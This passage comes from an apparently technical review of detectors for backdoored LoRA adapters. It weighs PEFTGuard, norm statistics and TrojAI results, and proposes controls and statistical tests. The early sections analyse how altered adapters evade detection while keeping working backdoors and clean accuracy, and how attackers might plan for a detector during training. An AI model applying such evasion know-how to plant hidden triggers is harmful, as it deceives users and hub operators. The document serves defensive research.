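Optimised changes did get adapters past PEFTGuard. Sun and colleagues conclude that such changes "significantly degrade the overall performance of the model" and therefore disadvantage the attacker. Their main example, a film-review classifier, supports this conclusion. PEFTGuard labelled 92% of the adapters benign, but attack success fell to 0.139 and clean accuracy fell from 0.971 to 0.449, which is too low for the classifier to be useful.

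In another setting, the altered adapters classified no reviews correctly and none of their backdoors worked, but PEFTGuard still flagged 29% of the adapters. This is further evidence that PEFTGuard detects traces of poisoned training rather than a working backdoor.

The conclusion fits the middle settings much less well. In one of them, PEFTGuard labelled 65% of the adapters benign, and average attack success fell by about a fifth, to about 0.79. Clean accuracy stayed at 0.971, so a user who tested the adapter on ordinary reviews would notice no difference. A second setting had almost the same results.

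Some of the strongest changes barely affected performance on the advertised task. Sun and colleagues single out three settings in which 100%, 100% and 86.8% of the adapters evaded detection, and write that both clean accuracy and attack success dropped notably. Attack success fell to between 0.408 and 0.570, but clean accuracy fell substantially in only one setting, to 0.834. In the other two it was 0.969 and 0.970, almost the same as before the changes.

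A backdoor that works about half the time can still be dangerous. Sun and colleagues keep weak backdoors in PADBench for this reason, though their concern is toxic output. The harm is smaller for a film-review classifier, but the same attack on a spam filter would let through about half of the attacker's messages.

### What the averages leave out

Sun and colleagues report the share of adapters that passed and the average attack success separately. An attacker needs an adapter that both passes and has a working backdoor, and readers can't tell from these figures how many altered adapters met both conditions.

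Suppose there are 100 altered adapters, of which 65 pass. Suppose also that the backdoor always works in 79 of them and never works in the other 21, so that average attack success is 0.79. The following two cases both fit these figures:

| | Passed, backdoor works | Passed, backdoor broken | Flagged, backdoor works | Flagged, backdoor broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case for the attacker | 44 | 21 | 35 | 0 |
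| Best case for the attacker | 65 | 0 | 14 | 21 |

The worst case could arise if the changes that fool the detector also break the backdoor, and the best case if some adapters are easier to alter than others.

The 65 adapters that passed must have had an average attack success of at least 0.68, because the overall average was 0.79 and the 35 flagged adapters could have averaged at most 1. The adapters that evaded detection in this setting therefore kept fairly effective backdoors on average.

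For this setting, Sun and colleagues report attack success as 0.791 ± 0.354. They don't define the second number, but it is probably the standard deviation across adapters. For values between 0 and 1 with mean m, the standard deviation is at most √(m(1 − m)), which is 0.41 here, and it reaches this limit only if every value is 0 or 1. The reported spread is close to the limit, so the changes seem to have left many backdoors nearly intact and disabled others, rather than weakening all of them by a fifth.

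This pattern is even clearer in the setting where all the adapters passed and clean accuracy was 0.969. Attack success was 0.455 ± 0.481, and the largest standard deviation possible with that mean is 0.498. If 0.481 is a standard deviation across adapters, roughly 40% to 50% of them passed with a backdoor that worked on more than half of triggered reviews, and the backdoor almost never worked in most of the others.

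The average therefore overstates how much an attacker loses if they can check each adapter before publishing it. The attacker in Sun and colleagues' threat model can do this, since they monitor attack success. Sun and colleagues could measure the risk better by counting the altered adapters that evade detection, do the advertised task well and keep attack success above some minimum.

However, these pass rates apply to an attacker with an almost exact copy of the detector. They might be lower if the hub had trained PEFTGuard on different adapters or used a different network, but Sun and colleagues report no such test. The 65% rate also has a reported spread of 13 percentage points around it.

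### Attackers who plan for the detector during training

Sun and colleagues altered adapters that had already finished training. An attacker could instead take the detector into account during training, so that the adapter learns the task and the backdoor while its weights stay inconspicuous. This might harm the adapter less, because training can repair damage that a later change would leave in place. Of the studies described at length here, the three with detectors for q, k, v or o updates, including PEFTGuard, did not test this approach.

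Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report 100% accuracy, but they assume an attacker who doesn't try to evade their detector. They describe robustness to attackers who do as an open problem, and they cite earlier work in which backdoors were harder to detect from the weights.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* assumes a stronger attacker, who controls the whole training procedure, including the loss function and when training stops. In Lelle's experiments, however, the attacker only adds poisoned examples to an ordinary training recipe. The norm statistic's perfect score on the 1.5B model was therefore also measured on adapters that nobody had tried to disguise.

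Defenders could, for example, add altered adapters to the training set with the label "backdoored". Sun and colleagues don't report whether this restores PEFTGuard's accuracy. Even if it did, an attacker could copy the new detector and alter adapters to evade it, so a convincing test would need several rounds of attack and retraining.

### Whether a strong backdoor has to be visible

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect attackers who try to evade detection to face a trade-off between an effective backdoor and an inconspicuous update. If a backdoor works because the update concentrates on a few directions, making the update less concentrated should weaken the backdoor. They did not test this hypothesis.

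The PEFTGuard results offer some evidence that altering an adapter to avoid detection also weakens its backdoor. In one series of increasingly strong changes, the share of adapters that evaded detection rose from 16% to 65% and then to 100%, while average attack success fell from 0.983 to 0.791 and then to 0.455. But this series covers only changes to finished adapters, and an attacker who plans ahead may lose less attack success.

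Evidence from unaltered adapters suggests that how well a backdoor works is only loosely related to how easy it is to detect. PEFTGuard, once trained on AdaLoRA adapters, detects all the backdoored ones in its test set, although their backdoors seldom work. In Lelle's experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B, adapters trained on just 7 poisoned examples have backdoors that work on 66% of triggered prompts. Yet their average norm score is the same as that of clean adapters, without any effort by the attacker to hide them. A detector that uses more of the weights might still find them.

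A backdoored update could also, in principle, have the same singular values as a benign one, because singular values measure only how strongly an update acts. Its singular vectors determine which inputs it responds to and what it adds to the output. It is not known whether training can produce a backdoored update with benign singular values while preserving both the advertised task and the backdoor.

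Detectors that run the model measure the backdoor's effect more directly. When a test input resembles the trigger, a strong backdoor changes the output, and rearranging the weights can't hide this change unless it also weakens the backdoor. Such an input is hard to find, however, and Lelle notes that an attacker who knows which test phrases defenders commonly use could choose a trigger unlike any of them.

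To measure the trade-off between attack success and evasion, researchers would need to find the highest attack success that an attacker can reach at each detection rate. Testing a few fixed settings can show that evasion is possible, but not the smallest loss of attack success needed to achieve it.

### Defences that do not rely on one classifier

A hub can probably make evasion harder by using two kinds of check, because an attacker would have to get past both. Lelle combined the norm statistic with the detector that runs the model, flagging an adapter if either one did. On the 1.5B model, the second detector missed six weak backdoors when its test phrases had nothing in common with the trigger, and the norm statistic caught all six. On the 7B model, the norm statistic added nothing. None of these adapters was designed to evade either check.

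A defender can also try to remove a possible backdoor without first deciding whether there is one. Sun and colleagues tried three methods on a backdoored IMDB adapter, using 2,500 clean reviews of each class:

| Treatment | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 96.9% |
| Further training on clean data | 9.8% | 93.9% |
| DPO | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| Fine-mixing | 7.2% | 96.1% |

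Fine-mixing blends the backdoored weights with the original model's weights and then trains on clean data. It lowered the attack success rate to close to the 4.6% measured without an attack and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. DPO removed the backdoor completely but ruined the classifier. It also needs examples that contain the trigger, which a defender normally doesn't have.

Altering an adapter's weights to fool a classifier wouldn't by itself protect the backdoor from this kind of treatment, although Sun and colleagues did not test the treatment on the altered adapters. It also takes much more work than a scan, because the defender needs clean data for the adapter's task and has to train the model again for every upload. This loses the main advantage of judging adapters from their weights alone.

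## What an accuracy near 100% establishes

An accuracy near 100% can be weak evidence of how well a detector would work on a hub, even if no attacker tries to evade detection. The published figures come from small test sets in which a single research group made all the adapters and half of them have a backdoor. A hub hosts adapters from many unrelated people, and probably very few of those adapters have a backdoor.

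### What 100 test adapters can establish

A typical PADBench test set has 50 benign and 50 backdoored adapters. The chance of guessing all 100 labels correctly is about 1 in 10³⁰, so luck is not a plausible explanation for a perfect score. The weights of these adapters clearly contain information about how they were trained.

Such a test is much less informative about rare errors. If a detector's true false positive rate is p, the chance that it flags none of n benign adapters is (1 − p)^n. A detector that flags 1% of benign adapters would therefore flag none of the 50 in about 60% of such tests. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing no false positives is

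p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a detector flags none of 50 benign adapters, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its false positive rate is 5.8%, so it could still flag about one benign adapter in 17. The same bound applies to the share of backdoored adapters it misses if it catches all 50 in a test.

| Benign adapters tested, none flagged | Upper bound on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 4 (clean adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B in the norm experiment) | 53% |
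| 50 (a PADBench test set) | 5.8% |
| 150 (the three 20-number detectors together) | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In the first row, from *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, no false positive was possible because Lelle set the threshold at the highest of the four clean scores. The formula still applies to a threshold chosen this way. In the third row, the 2.0% bounds the average rate of three separate detectors, and any one of them could have a higher rate.

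A researcher would need to test about 3,000 benign adapters without an error to show that the false positive rate is below 0.1%. PADBench has 5,900, but they cover many base models and settings, and most of them are training data.

Sun and colleagues report several accuracies as 100.00% ± 0.00%. The ± 0.00% is the spread across the three training runs, apparently on the same test adapters, so it doesn't measure how much the accuracy would vary with new adapters. Three perfect runs give ± 0.00% whether the test set has 100 adapters or 10. For the InsertSent attack on AG News, the reported accuracy is 98.33% ± 0.47%. Drawing another 100 adapters from the same source would typically change it by √(0.983 × 0.017 / 100), or 1.3 percentage points, nearly three times the reported spread.

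All of these bounds assume that new adapters come from the same source as the test adapters. They account for sampling error in the test set but not for changes in how the adapters are trained.

### Alarms when backdoors are rare

Suppose a hub hosts 10,000 adapters and 10 of them are backdoored. A detector that catches 99% of backdoored adapters and flags 1% of benign ones would flag all or nearly all of the 10, along with about 100 of the 9,990 benign adapters, so only about 9% of the adapters it flagged would be backdoored.

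In general, if a share π of all adapters is backdoored, d is the share of those that the detector catches and f is its false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The next table applies this to the same hub, with d fixed at 99%.

| False positive rate | Benign adapters flagged | Backdoored adapters flagged (average) | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
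| 5.8% | 579 | 9.9 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 9.9 | 91% |

Half of the flagged adapters are actually backdoored when the false positive rate is about as low as the share of backdoored adapters. No published test comes close to showing a rate that low. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because a detector that never flags anything would be 99.9% accurate on this hub, where 0.1% of adapters are backdoored.

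The figure of one backdoored adapter in 1,000 is an assumption, because there seems to be no published measurement of how common they are. At a false positive rate of 1%, half of the alarms would be right if one adapter in 100 were backdoored. If one in 100,000 were backdoored, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be right.

Running a detector on the whole hub would not show whether it contains any backdoored adapters. The detector would flag about 110 uploads if the hub contained the assumed 10 backdoored adapters, and about 100 if it contained none. A count of that size varies by about 10 by chance, and nobody knows the false positive rate precisely enough to subtract the expected number of false positives.

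The size of the hub is also uncertain. The count of more than 10,000 adapters dates from January 2024, and Lelle gives no source for the later figure of hundreds of thousands. If the hub has 300,000 adapters, a false positive rate of 1% would produce about 3,000 false alarms, and 5.8% would produce more than 17,000.

### A first filter before slower tests

With so many false alarms, a hub shouldn't delete an adapter or accuse its author just because a detector flagged it, but it could use the detector to choose which adapters to examine more closely. In the example with 10,000 adapters and a 1% false positive rate, the detector flags about 110. One in 11 of these is backdoored, compared with one in 1,000 of all the adapters. Among the 9,890 that the detector doesn't flag, the expected number of backdoored adapters is 0.1.

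The main argument for using weights at this stage is that scanning them takes little compute. At one second per adapter, which is more than Lelle's norm statistic needs, one processor could scan 300,000 adapters in three and a half days. The defender also doesn't have to guess the trigger.

A second test then has far fewer adapters to process. If it catches 90% of the remaining backdoored adapters and flags 5% of the benign ones, it would flag about nine backdoored adapters and five benign ones, so 64% of the final alarms would be correct.

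This calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated errors. Across 34 adapters, Lelle found a rank correlation of 0.74 between the norm statistic and the score of the detector that runs the model. But 30 of those adapters were poisoned, and both scores tend to rise with the amount of poison. For false alarms, the correlation among clean adapters is what matters, and four clean adapters are too few to measure it.

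The order of tests also differs from Lelle's combined detector, which flags an adapter if either test flags it. That rule catches more backdoors, but the tests' false positive rates roughly add up. If two independent tests each had a 1% false positive rate, the rule would flag about 2% of benign adapters, compared with 0.01% if the hub acted only when both tests flagged an adapter.

In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report on the TrojAI programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) also advise against relying on one safeguard. They recommend combining checks on where data and models come from with filtering and monitoring while the model is in use. Adapters that pass a hub's first filter still need these safeguards, because a PEFTGuard classifier trained on one attack can miss every backdoor made with another. The estimate of 0.1 missed adapters therefore holds only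 for attacks the classifier was trained on.

### Separating two recipes without recognising a backdoor

A meta-classifier can use any difference between the backdoored and benign adapters in its collection, even one unrelated to the backdoors, which researchers call a shortcut.

Suppose a laboratory trains its benign adapters for 200 steps and its backdoored ones for 220. The longer training makes the updates slightly larger, and a classifier learns to flag large updates. It labels every test adapter correctly because the laboratory made the test adapters in the same way. On a hub, it would also flag benign adapters that were trained for longer. The published collections make several less obvious shortcuts possible.

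A classifier could reach this accuracy by detecting the attacker's output text. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that in heavily poisoned adapters, the strongest direction promotes "HACK" tokens. An adapter trained to reply "HACKED" to every input would probably have a similar direction, although it has no trigger and its behaviour is obvious to any user.

However, unusual output can't be the whole explanation. On IMDB and AG News, the backdoored adapters write only labels that benign adapters also write, and the same is true of Lelle's filter for prompt injections. PEFTGuard made 13 errors in 2,400 classifications on the IMDB and AG News sets and none in 900 on the three main sets with insults or toxic text as output. Unusual output may make detection slightly easier, but each test adapter counts three times, so a few difficult adapters could account for all 13 errors.

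Ordinary labels allow a different shortcut. The four categories of AG News are equally common, so if an attacker relabels a random 5% of the examples as "World", that label's share rises from 25% to 28.75%. A classifier might detect the resulting bias towards "World". An honest author could produce the same bias by training on a slightly unbalanced news dataset.

The mix of training data is a greater concern for the 20-number detector, because the datasets behind its poisoned adapters are unknown. For each base model, the benign test set has 12 or 13 adapters from each of four datasets (Alpaca, Dolly, GSM8K and SQuAD-v2). Even with no false positives among 12 or 13 adapters, the upper bound on the false-positive rate for any one dataset is above 20%. All four datasets also appear in calibration, so the results don't measure how the detector classifies benign adapters for unfamiliar tasks.

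The existing adapters would be enough for a first test of whether the detector wrongly flags benign adapters trained on a dataset that is new to it. The calibration set includes 50 benign adapters trained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. One could fit the detector without these 50 and count how many of them it flags. Z-PEFT's poor result on toxic-backdoors-alpaca, where the benign adapters were also new to it, is already some reason for concern.

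Weight size is the third candidate, and the evidence on it is mixed. Norms worked best for Lelle on Qwen 2.5 1.5B and worst for Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. Huster and colleagues divide each weight tensor by its standard deviation, which removes its overall size, and their classifier still detects backdoors in many TrojAI rounds. Size is therefore not the only signal in weights, but it could still be important for PEFTGuard. Scaling every update to the same norm before training and testing the network would check this, but Sun and colleagues report no such test.

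A shortcut such as update size can be useful if it also works outside the laboratory. Size would be a good warning sign, whatever its cause, if poisoning nearly always produced large updates and harmless training rarely did. It would fail if many honest authors also made large updates, or if attackers learned to make small ones. Only tests on other kinds of benign adapters can show how often honest authors make large updates.

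### Controls that are missing

The examples that Lelle adds to poison an adapter combine three changes: they repeat malicious prompts, begin with a fixed phrase and have the wrong label. Four kinds of adapter would separate the effects:

| Extra copies of malicious prompts | Correct label, "INJECTION" | Wrong label, "BENIGN" |
|---|---|---|
| Without the phrase | repeated examples only | labelling errors |
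| With the phrase | harmless phrase | backdoor |

Lelle trained only adapters of the last kind and adapters without extra copies. If the norm statistic also flagged the adapters with labelling errors, it would be responding to contradictory answers, which are common in honestly collected data. Adapters whose backdoors don't work score high, which is some reason to suspect this. Training the three missing kinds with three seeds each would take only nine short runs.

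PADBench also has no adapters trained on toxic responses without a trigger, the control for toxic output mentioned earlier. For toxic-backdoors-hard, one could make them by deleting the Manchester United sentence from the prompts. A hub might want to remove such adapters, but they have no backdoor.

Harmless trigger words are a harder case. An author might train an adapter to answer in a fixed data format whenever a prompt begins with "/json", and explain this in the adapter's description. The adapter connects a rare token to a fixed behaviour, so its weights might look much like those of a backdoored adapter. It is harmless because the author discloses the keyword and the behaviour hurts nobody, but neither fact is recorded in the weights. A detector that uses only weights cannot reliably distinguish the two, so a person or a second test has to.

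The distinction can also be unclear when nobody planned the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, which arise when a model learns a misleading pattern from ordinary data, such as always associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Attackers may be able to exploit these much as they would a planted backdoor. If a detector flags an adapter for such a weakness, the flag counts as a false positive under the training label, but the user may have good reason to want it.

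The most useful missing control is a set of adapters from unrelated people, whose training would differ in learning rate, length, random seed and task all at once. The set wouldn't need perfect labels. If backdoors are as rare as one in 1,000, almost every alarm on a random sample of uploads is false, so the share of flagged uploads is a good estimate of the false positive rate. For example, flagging 50 of 1,000 uploads would indicate a rate close to 5%. Researchers would first have to check that each adapter fits the detector's base model. Sun and colleagues, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, and Lelle do not report such a count.

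### Evidence from contests with hidden test models

TrojAI comes closer to an independent test than any of the adapter studies. In most rounds, the organisers release labelled clean and poisoned models for training and withhold a test set and a holdout set. Participants submit a detector to a server, which runs it on the test models and publishes the score on a leaderboard. This prevents participants from adjusting the detector to the individual test models, which they could do with a public benchmark such as PADBench.

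The server reports the AUC and the cross entropy, which is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the detector gave to the correct label. For a single model, −log q is 0.69 if the detector answers 50% and 4.6 if it gives the correct label only a 1% chance. A detector that ranks models well but gives badly calibrated probabilities therefore has a high cross entropy. Reporting cross entropy would expose the problem seen with several adapter detectors, whose AUC stays high on unfamiliar adapters while their accuracy falls to about 50%.

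After years of these rounds, Reese and colleagues describe weight analysis as fast and most effective on smaller models when the defender has reference models for comparison. They write that its effectiveness "degrades significantly" on large, complex models because the traces of a backdoor become too small to distinguish statistically. They consider trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the backdoor, arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially as the models grew, though it takes much more computation.

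This conclusion applies only partly to adapters, which contain just the change made in fine-tuning. It fits Lelle's results on Qwen 2.5 7B well, but not PEFTGuard's results on models of that size and larger.

Testing on hidden models doesn't rule out shortcuts either. If the organisers make the training and test models with the same procedure, any accidental difference between clean and poisoned models appears in both sets, and a classifier can rely on it. Huster and colleagues scored near chance in the round with unfamiliar test models and triggers, which shows how much a score can depend on the similarity between training and test models.

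The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022, a separate contest, adds only limited evidence, because Huster and colleagues again tested their detector on models from the same source as the training models. The organisers built attacks designed to evade detection and released 250 labelled models for each of four image tasks, half of them poisoned. They released the test models without labels, so Huster and colleagues tested on random tenths of the labelled models, 25 at a time if they drew them separately for each task, and averaged the results over several trials.

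There seems to be no comparable contest for LoRA adapters. Pitzalis and colleagues tested detectors independently of Sun and colleagues, but used PADBench's own adapters. In a stricter test, a second group would make new adapters with its own code, seeds and data, add the missing controls and keep the labels secret. Making 3,000 benign adapters with Lelle's recipe would require training on about 10 million examples in total. A detector that flagged none of those adapters would have a false positive rate below about 0.1% on adapters of that kind.
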